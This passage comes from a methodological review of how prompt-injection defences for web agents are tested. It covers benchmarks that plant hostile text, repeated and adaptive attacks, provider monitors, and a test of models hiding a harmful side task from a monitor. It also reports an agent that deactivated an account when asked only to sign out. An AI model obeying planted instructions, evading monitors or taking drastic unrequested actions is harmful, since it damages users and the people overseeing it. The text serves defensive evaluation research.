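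Training on one design made the dependence worse. Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, scored 23.0% on the oldest version after training on it, but its score fell steadily to 9.7% on the fifth version, which represents current design. This matters for defences that train the model, since their builders usually have only one version of each site to train on. Larger models may cope better with redesigns, and *TIMEWARP* didn't test resistance to attack. But if one team tests a screenshot-based defence before a site's redesign and another team tests a rival afterwards, the redesign alone could cause a difference in utility of ten points or more.

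WAREX tests for a different kind of instability. It is a proxy that sits between the agent's browser and the website and can decrypt, alter and re-encrypt the traffic. Kara and colleagues used it to imitate three common faults: a ten-second network delay followed by an error page, a server error, and page scripts that load ten seconds late. A sensible user would respond to each by refreshing the page. They ran agents based on GPT-4o on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager, and report that task success dropped significantly.

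They ran each benchmark normally, with faults, and with the proxy in place but no faults. Anyone using a proxy should copy this last control, which separates the effect of the faults from any effect of the proxy. They also tested an instruction telling the agent to refresh after an error, as one would test a defence. Defences against hostile pages should be tested with faults too, because one that treats every odd-looking page as an attack might do well on a flawless copy but constantly stop the agent on a real network. WAREX can also insert hostile elements, and Kara and colleagues used it to add a malicious pop-up to REAL's pages. The same method would work on a live site without changing anything on the server, within the limits described earlier.

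### Live sites with managed accounts

Some tasks make little sense without a real account on a real site. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can handle routine security and privacy chores, such as refusing cookies, changing data-sharing settings and signing out old sessions. Its 138 distinct tasks run on 28 live websites and involve no attacker.

The correct action in these tasks depends on the starting state. If the task is to switch off marketing cookies, an agent that always clicks the switch will succeed when the cookies are on and fail when they are already off. Ramesh and colleagues therefore included both starting positions for every on/off setting, for a total of 200 task instances. Testing both exposed a strong bias towards acting even when the setting was already correct. In one configuration, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed half of the tasks that involved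 an on/off switch.

Since the researchers couldn't reset the servers, they restored each setting through the website's own pages. A browser extension recorded a person's clicks while they put the account into the required state, and software replayed those clicks before each run. A stored browser profile with a logged-in Google account handled many of the logins. Replaying the clicks avoids opening a new account for every run, but it restores only what an ordinary user can change back. The recordings also identify buttons by their position in the page's code, so a redesign could break them.

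Testing on live websites also restricts which sites a study can use. Ramesh and colleagues excluded sites that ask for a second login factor, biometric checks or sensitive personal details, which ruled out banks. The excluded accounts are probably the ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Harm to people outside the test

When Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked to sign out of Pinterest during these experiments, it deactivated the account. It was a test account, so nobody else was harmed, but the incident shows that an agent can take drastic actions on a live site even without an attacker. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) train agents on cloned sites in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, partly because real sites are unsafe to explore.

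Tests of attacks and misuse carry more risk, because the measurement only works if some of the harmful actions succeed. In SafeArena, the GPT-4o agent completed about 87 of the harmful requests. A reset erases the effects on self-hosted sites, but the same run on live sites would have left site operators and other users to deal with them. A careful study would also repeat the run several times for each defence. The baseline with no defence, which every comparison needs, would usually do the most damage.

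Less dramatic tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. A seller may pack an order that the agent placed by mistake, and a hotel may turn guests away because of a false booking. Hostile text that a tester posts in a public forum could misdirect other people's agents until someone removes it. An apology and a refund can deal with some of this, but the tester may not know who read the post.

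Copies reduce these risks only if the agent can't leave them. An agent on a self-hosted shop can still follow a link to a real website or send data to one if it has internet access. The interaction tests in *WebAnything* disable external network access, and attack tests should do the same by default. If a test must use live sites, the researchers can restrict it to accounts and pages they own, and have a proxy stop any purchase, message or deletion before it reaches the server. They are then counting attempted actions rather than completed ones, and have to make this clear in the paper.

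### Public safety benchmarks

The main public benchmarks for web-agent safety use several of these environments.

| Benchmark | Threat | Environment | Reset | Scorer | Public materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Outsiders plant text that the agent reads | Self-hosted forum and code-hosting site | Restore containers | Language model for diversion, program for the attacker's final goal | Code, data, attack templates |
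| SafeArena | The user makes harmful requests | Four self-hosted sites | Restore containers | Programs and human reviewers | Code and tasks |
| ST-WebAgentBench | No attacker; the agent breaks a policy | Self-hosted business applications | Restore containers | Programs for the task and for each policy | Code, tasks, policies |
| BrowserART (Kumar and colleagues) | The user makes harmful requests | Synthetic pages and some real sites | Not possible on the real sites | Counts an attempt as a success | Test suite |
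| RedTeamCUA | Outsiders plant text that the agent reads | Virtual desktop with self-hosted sites | Restore the desktop and sites | Programs, plus a language model for attempts | Attack template, evaluation data |
| WebSP-Eval, by Ramesh and colleagues | No attacker; the agent mishandles a security setting | 28 live sites | Replay recorded clicks | Panel of three language models | Code and data |

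The first three benchmarks all take at least some of their sites from WebArena or VisualWebArena. This makes their results easier to compare, but a defence tuned to those few sites could do well on all three. Their scores also can't be averaged, because the benchmarks test different threats.

ST-WebAgentBench's main measure, completion under policy (CuP), combines utility and safety in one number. For $T$ tasks, let $c_t$ be 1 if the agent completed task $t$, and let $v_{tk}$ be 1 if it broke policy $k$ during that task. Then

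$$\mathrm{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \prod_{k} (1 - v_{tk}).$$

Under CuP, a task counts only if the agent completed it and broke none of the policies that applied. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a policy in 24 of those 60. Its completion rate is 60% and its CuP is 36%. If a defence reduces completions to 50 but only 5 of them involve violations, CuP rises to 45%. An agent that does nothing scores zero, so CuP avoids the main weakness of the attack success rate.

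CuP also depends heavily on how many policies apply. The benchmark averages about eight per task. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of breaking each of eight policies, its CuP would be only about two thirds of its completion rate ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). With two policies, it would be about 90% of the completion rate. CuP figures are therefore comparable only when the same policies apply. An agent that gives up harmlessly and one that fails the task after deleting a customer's records also both score zero, so papers should report the violation rate alongside CuP.

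### Combining copies with a small live sample

A reasonable design is to run the full comparison on copies and a small number of tasks on live sites. The ranking comes from the copies, because both defences can start every case from the same state, face the same hostile content and run as many times as the budget allows. Copies also allow attacks that would be unacceptable on a real site.

The live sample can show whether a defence works at all on real websites. For example, a content filter might raise false alarms on real advertisements, a defence might fail on pages with consent banners, or bot detection might block it on half of the sites. Thirty tasks are enough to reveal failures this large. Both defences should run on each live task at nearly the same time, so that any change to the site affects both. Kim and colleagues did this with the systems in their study to limit the effect of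 changing search results.

A live sample of 30 tasks is too small to confirm a close ranking. At a success rate near 70%, the standard error is about 8 points, so if two defences differ by 5 points on the copies, the live results will provide little evidence about which is better. The sample is also too small to establish safety. Even if none of 30 independent live attack runs succeeds, the true rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the live tasks include no hostile content, which is often the only responsible choice, they provide no information about attack resistance. The claim that one defence resists attacks better then rests entirely on the copies, and the live sample supports only the claim that the defence was usable on those sites on the test date.

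## What can be held fixed when the model sits behind a closed API?

A tester can store a copy of a website and reset it before every run, but nobody outside the provider can do this with a model behind a closed API. The provider may retire the model, change its behaviour without changing its name, return different outputs for identical requests, or alter the filters and instructions around the model. These problems have different causes, so solving one may leave the other three.

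### Retired snapshots

Requests to a retired snapshot fail, so the change is at least obvious. Providers usually retire snapshots to free capacity. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that it retires models to make room for new ones, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again, but this doesn't help researchers who want to rerun an experiment now.

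Notice periods vary. The ones below come from that page, from OpenAI's deprecation policy and from Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Provider | Notice before shutdown | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months, ending January 14, 2027 |
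| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ending November 30, 2026 |
| Google | Advance notice of the exact date, plus a table of earliest possible dates | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: shut down 111 days after release |

OpenAI gave half its stated minimum notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons. This affects attack research because RL-Hammer's headline result, which Saban considers partly reproducible, can only be rerun while GPT-4o is available. Anthropic's notice period has become shorter since an older copy of its *Model Deprecations* page gave a minimum of six months, subject to a footnote. Sixty days is less time than many conferences take to review a paper, so a reviewer could ask for another experiment on a model that is no longer available.

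Models built specifically to operate a computer have also been short-lived. OpenAI scheduled its March 2025 computer-use preview to shut down on July 23, 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that relays an email from the company. Google shut down its October 2025 equivalent on July 28, 2026, according to *Gemini Docs*, from the change tracker Tech Dev Notes.

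A defence that involves training a closed model can no longer be run once the provider retires that model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the base model, and from January 6, 2027 even existing customers can't create new ones through its self-serve platform. After that date, a second team couldn't use the platform to repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model.

Researchers can sometimes get more time with a model snapshot. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a snapshot that Anthropic has retired may still be running there. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Its model list can also include shutdown dates, which researchers should check before choosing a model for a long study.

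### Changes under an unchanged name

Providers design some model names to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes a similar alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. A paper that gives only such a name doesn't identify the model tested. Using a dated snapshot name, where the provider offers one, avoids this ambiguity.

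A fixed model can still behave differently if the software around it changes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, without changing the models' names, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both worse at understanding images. OpenAI reported better results on visual tasks, including computer use, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Suppose a team had tested a screenshot-based agent without a defence on September 23 and with one on September 26. The second agent would have understood the pages better because of the fix, and the team would have attributed any resulting change in the results, for better or worse, to the defence.

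Settings can also stop working without the provider's own researchers noticing. In a test of whether models could carry out a harmful side task undetected, Anthropic used a request setting that made models think after every tool call. The setting had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, so that model thought much less often and the monitoring model had less to detect. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, its published report on that model's testing, and called its earlier comparison unfair.

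OpenAI announced its image fix, but researchers can't rely on every change being announced. One way to detect unannounced changes is to send the same set of requests at regular intervals and compare the results. For a web agent, the requests might be saved pages with a known task. Researchers would then compare how often the agent chooses each action, since the wording of its reasoning varies even when the model hasn't changed.

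Such a check detects large changes more easily than small ones. With 100 independent attacked cases on each date, a fall in ASR from 30% to 12% is more than three standard errors, while a fall from 30% to 25% is less than one. Next-word probabilities would reveal smaller changes, because they can shift without altering the chosen word, but OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why temperature 0 does not give identical outputs

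A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. As it approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, so a temperature of 0 removes the random choice. The output will then be the same on every run only if the scores are also the same.

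The scores are sums of very many small products, and computers round after each operation, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

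The order of addition can change because providers process many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at different times. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

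An agent can diverge at any step of a run. If each step had an independent 2% chance of producing a different action, about 26% of 15-step runs would include at least one ($1 - 0.98^{15}$). A different click also brings up a different page, so later steps start from different input.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. It tested GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's API, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model on a local machine. Each prompt ran 20 or 30 times, and the prompts included requests for summaries, advice and short translations. The main measure was the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. At temperature 0 it was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7 it was 0.99 for both.

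Nicholson calls the variation "drift", but she compared identical requests and did not track either model over time. She also describes 0.24 as different outputs about a quarter of the time, but the measure is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. A score of 0.24 corresponds to about five distinct answers in 20 runs or seven in 30, and one of those answers might account for most of the runs. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 0.05 over 20 runs or 0.03 over 30.

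The study is weak evidence for a general difference between closed and open models, because it tested only one of each and the two differ in much more than where they run. The Llama result is also puzzling, because Nicholson fixed the random seeds and processed one request at a time, which should have removed the batching effect. She cites earlier work in which models of about that size were fully consistent. Her data and code were not yet public, and the GPT-4o-mini snapshot she names, dated May 2025, doesn't appear in OpenAI's deprecation table, which lists one from July 2024. The study does support the modest claim that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text. It didn't involve web pages or actions, so it can't show how often an agent would click on something different when a run is repeated.

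On the newest closed models, researchers often can't set the temperature. OpenAI doesn't allow a custom value for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic first rejected non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models, then removed the setting in the API version of October 21, 2026. An older harness that sets the temperature to 0 will therefore get an error until it is edited. Since researchers can no longer try to eliminate variation between runs this way, they have to measure it by repeating runs.

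### Safeguards and harnesses on the provider's side

A provider can screen a model's inputs and outputs or add its own instructions to the request. Providers disclose some of these measures. The release notes reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026) describe a computer-use tool for Gemini 3.5 Flash with configurable safety policies and prompt-injection detection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor alongside supported agent requests, and the monitor can raise a safety alert or stop a conversation for review.

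An "undefended" baseline may already include a defence, because the provider may run its own filter behind the API. If that filter catches most of the attacks, a similar filter added by a researcher will seem to add almost nothing, even if it would work well alone. The provider can also update its filter between two experiments, and the researcher will see only a change in the attack success rate.

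Researchers can see part of this in logs. They can distinguish an API error, a stopped conversation and a refusal written by the model, and papers should count these separately. A stopped conversation shouldn't count as the model resisting an attack, for the same reason that a page blocked by bot detection shouldn't. But if a filter quietly removes or labels a suspicious sentence, the researcher sees only that the agent ignored it, and can't distinguish this from a model that noticed the attack and carried on with its task.

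Providers have begun to host the harness as well. OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 2026, supplies a managed harness and can run the agent in a browser on OpenAI's servers. On October 30, OpenAI changed how that harness shortens long conversations by default, and introduced an optional reviewer model that approves or denies some of the agent's requests. Differences like these made harnesses hard to compare in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A team comparing defences should run its own harness and use the API only for the model's responses.

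### One browser test on two versions of Claude

Anthropic's internal browser test gives an idea of how large these effects can be. It inserts attacks into pages in 389 scenarios and gives the attacker ten tries at each. Without additional safeguards and with the models' standard thinking setting, at least one try succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Saban cites both figures, and they match Anthropic's system card. The card also reports results with two versions of Anthropic's safeguards.

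| Model | No safeguards | Previous safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36% | 1.54% | 2.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.20% | 1.03% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83% | 0.26% | 0.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29% | 1.03% | 0.51% |

In the table, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the rate by 48 points, and adding safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 47 or 48 points. The model update and the safeguards therefore had practically the same effect.

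The last row matters more for comparing defences. The safeguards that removed 47 or 48 points on Sonnet 4.5 removed less than one point on Sonnet 4.6, because there was hardly anything left to remove. They would have looked excellent in a paper that tested them on the older model, but might have looked useless in one that tested them on the newer model a few months later.

The size of the update's effect also depends on the test. In Anthropic's computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, the ASR without safeguards fell only from 19.0% to 14.4% between the same two models with a single try, and from 92.9% to 64.3% with 200 tries. The 200-try percentages in that test are all multiples of one fourteenth, so they probably rest on 14 attack goals. In the browser test, part of the 48-point fall could be due to an attacker better suited to older models.

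Outsiders can't check any of this by rerunning the test because Anthropic hasn't released the attack text. Saban marks the result "internal only". Outsiders also can't run their own test comparing the two models on Anthropic's API, because Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5.

Later figures don't extend the series. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31% of the time in Anthropic's newer browser test, which has 129 environments. Opus 4.6's figure was 2.83%, but it came from a different test, so the gap doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Comparing that with the 31% requires knowing that the safeguards were off in both cases.

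### An invented example: 20 points or 2

Suppose a team measures an undefended agent in March and finds an ASR of 30%. It spends the spring building a defence, tests it in June and gets 10%. The model's name hasn't changed, so the team reports a reduction of 20 points. A reviewer asks the team to rerun the undefended test, and the June ASR is 12%.

$$\underbrace{30 - 10}_{\text{reported reduction}} = \underbrace{(30 - 12)}_{\text{other changes since March}} + \underbrace{(12 - 10)}_{\text{defence in June}}$$

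The defence accounts for 2 points, and the other 18 come from whatever else changed. With 100 independent cases per test, the standard error of the 2-point difference is more than 4 points, so even that difference could be due to chance.

The defence may have helped much more in March. Perhaps it would have cut the 30% to 10% then too, and the provider has since fixed the same weakness. If the March version of the model is gone, nobody can find out, and the team can report only what the defence adds to the June model.

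*Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa et al., 2026) shows the same split in tests of models writing code for quantum computers. GPT-4o solved 44.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved 81.4% when it could look up documentation and had up to five chances to repair its code after an error. GPT-5.2 solved 61.6% without this help, so the newer model accounts for about 17 points of the 37-point gap and the help for about 20. Comparing only the first two scores could wrongly credit the help with the whole gap. The same help added 21 points on GPT-4o, so unlike Anthropic's safeguards, it was worth about the same on both models. There is no way to know in advance whether a new defence will help different models equally.

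### Interleaving, logging and stored trajectories

Interleaving the runs is the best protection against the mistake in the example. For each test case, the harness runs the undefended agent and every defended agent within a short time of each other, in random order, before moving to the next case. If the provider changes something partway through, the change affects all the agents about equally. If the date of the change is known, the team can also separately analyse the cases run before and after it. The main drawback is that each new study has to run its own baseline instead of reusing an old one.

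Interleaving runs of the different defences makes the comparison fair for the period in which they ran. The result may still not be repeatable a year later, and interleaving can't reveal an effect that the provider's filter masks in every run.

A team should log each request in enough detail for a later reader to tell what was requested. The log should include the model name in the request and any name in the response, the time, the API version and the platform. It should also include settings such as reasoning effort, processing tier and safety policy, even those left at their defaults, because defaults don't appear in the code and can change without any edit to it. Readers can then rule out many visible changes, although they still can't detect hidden ones from the log.

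Stored trajectories remain usable after the model is no longer available. Another team can apply a different success rule to them, check whether the provider's filter ended a run, or feed the stored pages to a detector that only classifies text. But it can't test a defence that changes the agent's actions, because the stored run contains no pages for the path the agent would have taken instead. The team can partly work around this by giving a newer model the stored history up to some point and comparing its next action with the recorded one. This tests only one decision at a time, and the history may lack reasoning that the provider never revealed.

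### An open-weight model as a permanent reference

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so a team can run the same model again months later. To run it the same way, the team also has to fix the serving software, including the numerical precision and the way it batches requests, and should record a checksum of the weights. The team should run the model on its own machines, because a company that hosts an open model can change the set-up or retire the model, just as the provider of a closed model can.

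The open reference model also helps to locate the cause of a change. If the closed model's undefended ASR falls from 30% to 12% while the open model's stays the same, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If both fall, the team should first suspect the website, the attack or its own harness.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so results on an old open model may be a poor guide to the agents people use. This is a good reason to test a current closed model as well. The open model is still useful as a reference because it stays the same. The lag becomes a problem if the open model can't do the tasks, because it will then also fail to carry out many attacks. A reference that has become too weak can be replaced, provided the team runs the old and new ones side by side once to link the two sets of results.

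The ranking of defences is much less certain to carry over from open to closed models, and effect sizes often won't. TRAP's attacks worked much more often on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5, so a defence has far more room to reduce successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1. The ranking may still hold, but some defences may depend on the model more than others. Repeating the user's request, for example, only helps if the reminder affects the model's behaviour, and that may vary between models. A rule in the harness that blocks all purchases should depend less on the model.

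Anthropic's safeguards offer a small test of whether defences rank the same across one company's closed models. The previous version did better than the updated one on three of the four models and worse on Sonnet 4.6. Each gap is only two scenarios out of 389, so the reversal could easily be chance. Even so, a ranking from one model would have been a poor basis for choosing between the versions. Researchers should test at least the leading defences on both the open reference and a current closed model. If the order differs, they should publish both rankings, because an average would not accurately describe either model.

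## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

The attack success rates (ASRs) of two defences may not be comparable even if both defences run on the same model, in the same week, on identical copies of the same websites. Researchers use the term for several different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines this problem in research on jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. Most of its argument also applies to web agents.

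### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about patients outside the trial, so they treat these percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. If one figure were for two years and the other for three, a larger trial wouldn't make them comparable, because they would estimate different things.

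An ASR is an estimate too. The quantity behind it depends on a threat model with three parts: a rule $s$ for what counts as success, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of attacker goals, and the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ under which the attacker works, such as access and number of tries. For a defence $d$, we can write it as

$$\alpha(d) = \Pr_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\text{the attacker achieves goal } g \text{ against } d \text{ under } \mathcal{C}\text{, judged by } s\,\right].$$

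Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that a difference between the quantities the ASRs are meant to measure would support the claim being made. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures the quantity it is supposed to.

A test can be invalid because its cases don't represent the threat. One published set of harmful requests includes ten about political activities, on the assumption that a model breaks OpenAI's policy by answering them. Chouldechova and colleagues read all ten and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two allowed requests. A model that answered all ten would score very badly, even though only one request clearly violated the policy. A test can also be invalid because its scorer makes more mistakes on one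 defence's outputs than on another's.

Using the same procedure for both defences is neither necessary nor sufficient for their attack success rates to measure the same thing. It is not sufficient because a benchmark stops being a fair test once a developer has trained on it, even if the benchmark itself is unchanged. It is not necessary because different tests can measure the same thing. For example, a test for toxic speech needs different material in English and French but can measure the same thing in both.

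### One try or 392

The paper's main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. One method had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 settings), picked the most promising one and counted a success if that response was harmful. The other method generated a single response.

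If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If an attack succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$ on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k = 392$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the tries are independent, which Chouldechova and colleagues don't state. If an attacker repeats the same text and the model responds in nearly the same way each time, 392 tries may be little more likely to produce a success than one. The formula also uses a single $p$, while the real tries were spread over 49 settings. This is harmless here because, if the average chance per try is 1%, uneven chances make at least one success slightly more likely.

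Differences between test cases matter much more. Here is an invented example with two defences.

| | Chance per try | ASR with 1 try | ASR with 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1% in every case | 1% | 98% |
| Defence B | 20% in one case out of ten, zero in the rest | 2% | 10% |

Defence A is better if the attacker has one try, but defence B is far better if the attacker has 392. Nobody could work this out from the two single-try figures, so an ASR at one attempt budget can't be converted to an ASR at another without knowing how the chance of success varies between cases.

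Real attack success rates can rise more slowly with repeated tries than the simple formula predicts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding environments: 4.7% with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try were independent and had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten tries and 99% with a hundred. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than the single-try average suggests.

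Extra tries can also make an attack look more sophisticated than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. An earlier study of the same model reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries, and 31% for plain requests with one try. The two studies used different scorers, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent 57-point advantage probably came from repetition and randomness. The equivalent check for web agents is to replay the original injection as many times as the improved attack was allowed to run.

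### Starting the attacker's task or finishing it

WASP's intermediate rate of 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts diverted agents, while its end-to-end rate of 6.0% counts attacks that reached their final goal. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{end-to-end}} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{intermediate}} \times \Pr(\text{finished} \mid \text{diverted}),$$

so only about one diversion in ten led to the attacker's goal. The agent may have recovered in the other cases, or it may have been too clumsy to do what the attacker wanted. A more capable model could be diverted less often and still do more damage.

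The two rates can also rank defences differently, because defences act at different points in a run. Suppose an undefended agent starts the attacker's task in 60% of cases and finishes it in 30%. A filter that removes two thirds of the hostile text might reduce these rates to 20% and 10%. A rule that requires the user's approval for every purchase might leave the first rate at 60% but cut the second to 3%. The filter would then rank above the approval rule on the intermediate rate but below it on the end-to-end rate. The end-to-end rate is closer to what users care about, but the intermediate rate shows how much of an agent's safety would disappear if the agent became better at finishing tasks.

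What counts as a successful attack also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on pages containing injections, most of them found on real websites. Some attackers only wanted to change the agent's answer, while others wanted it to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. With up to 64 tries, an adaptive attacker achieved 40.57% of the answer-only goals against Claude Sonnet 5, but 7.90% of those that required a change in an application. With the same attacker and budget, this agent's ASR could therefore be anywhere from about 8% to 41%, depending on the benchmark's mix of goals.

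### Averaging over attacks or taking the worst

A test usually includes several attack texts, and researchers can combine their results in at least three ways. Suppose a test has three texts and four cases. Text 1 succeeds in cases 1 and 2, text 2 succeeds in case 3, and text 3 never succeeds.

| Way of combining | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all texts and cases | 3 of 12 | 25% |
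| The single most effective text | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Any text succeeds in the case | 3 of 4 | 75% |

All three figures are reasonable, but they describe different attackers. The average describes an attacker who picks a text at random. The second figure describes one who posts the same text everywhere, and the third describes one who can tailor the text to each case or try every text. Jailbreaking papers have used the name "Top-1" for both the second and the third, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, so readers can't tell from the name which one was calculated.

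Average and worst-case ASRs can differ greatly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Saban's coding tests, the average over attack methods was 33.3%, while the most successful method reached 100%. Worst-case ASR also tends to rise with the number of attack texts tried, so the most successful of three texts shouldn't be compared with the most successful of twenty. If a tester picks the most successful text using the same cases on which its ASR is reported, some of its lead may be luck, and testing it on new cases would give a fairer figure.

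### Agents too weak to fail properly

Attack results are hard to interpret when the agent can't use a website properly. GPT-4o completed none of Saban's multi-step browser tasks, even without an attack. It kept clicking the same spot and never typed anything or switched tabs. In one of six attacked runs it stopped early, as the attacker wanted, which gives an attack success rate of 17%. Saban calls this figure an artefact because the task would have failed anyway.

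An agent can also have a low ASR because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. For example, one that can't find the "send" button won't leak much by email, even if it tries to follow every instruction it reads.

To separate resistance from inability, a tester can restrict the ASR to cases within the agent's ability. For case $j$, let $u_j$ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task when there is no attack. Let $a_j$ be 1 if it can complete the attacker's task when the user asks for it directly, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the attack succeeds. Then

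$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{able}} = \frac{\sum_j u_j\, a_j\, y_j}{\sum_j u_j\, a_j}.$$

Saban uses a simpler version with only $u_j$. For GPT-4o, every $u_j$ is zero, so the denominator is zero and the ASR is undefined. This seems right, because those runs don't show how well a working GPT-4o agent would resist. For his attacks based on the literature, the restriction changes 0 of 20 to 0 of 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 0 of 10 for GPT-5.4. The rate remains zero, but the evidence for GPT-5.4 is weaker because the 95% upper bound on its true rate rises from about 17% to 31%.

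Saban's version doesn't check whether the agent could have done what the attacker asked. Narisetty and colleagues checked this when one group of their tests gave an ASR of zero even without a defence. Their agent, which ran on a small open-weight model, could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so inability explained only part of the zero. In a run they inspected, the agent read the injected text, ignored it and answered the user's question.

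A model that can do the attacker's task may still refuse it when the user asks, so testers should determine $a_j$ with a harmless task of the same difficulty. They should also choose the cases using the undefended agent and keep the same cases for every defence. Otherwise, a defence that makes the agent fail at difficult tasks would be tested only on the easy ones. The unrestricted ASR is still worth reporting because it describes the agent as it works today.

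### Should every defence face the same attack?

A static attack uses the same text against every defence, so the attacker can't be the cause of a difference in the results, and another team can repeat the test exactly. But whoever chose the text did so without knowing the defence, so a defence may stop all of it and still have a weakness that an attacker could quickly find.

An adaptive attack looks for weaknesses in the defence it targets, so two defences will usually face different text. This is compatible with Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. If we want to know how often an attacker with a given level of access and budget succeeds, the text should differ, because a real attacker would adjust it, but the access and budget have to be the same for both defences.

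The main difficulty in comparing adaptive tests is that their results depend on the tester's skill. If an adaptive attack succeeds in 5% of cases, a better attacker might succeed in 50%, so the result is only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. If attacks succeed in 5% of cases against defence A and 30% against defence B, A may be stronger, or the tester may have attacked it less well. Saban describes his automated attacker's zero success rate as a ceiling in one place and a floor in another. It is a floor, since the attacker had few tries and the whole test cost about $10.

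Several re-evaluations show how much the choice of attack matters. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past most of twelve published defences, but they warned that their success rates can't be compared between defences.

### Jia and colleagues' re-evaluation of published defences

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested defences whose developers had reported strong results, including StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. The developers of these two had reported near-zero attack success, but mostly against a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. Resisting that instruction is weak evidence that a model will resist others.

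Jia and colleagues downloaded the released models and tested them with a wide range of attacker goals on ordinary text tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, without browsing. They report an attack success value from 0 to 1 instead of an attack success rate, because some tasks have graded scores. The table shows the results on their larger benchmark. The optimised attacks search for text that works on the model under test, which requires access to its weights.

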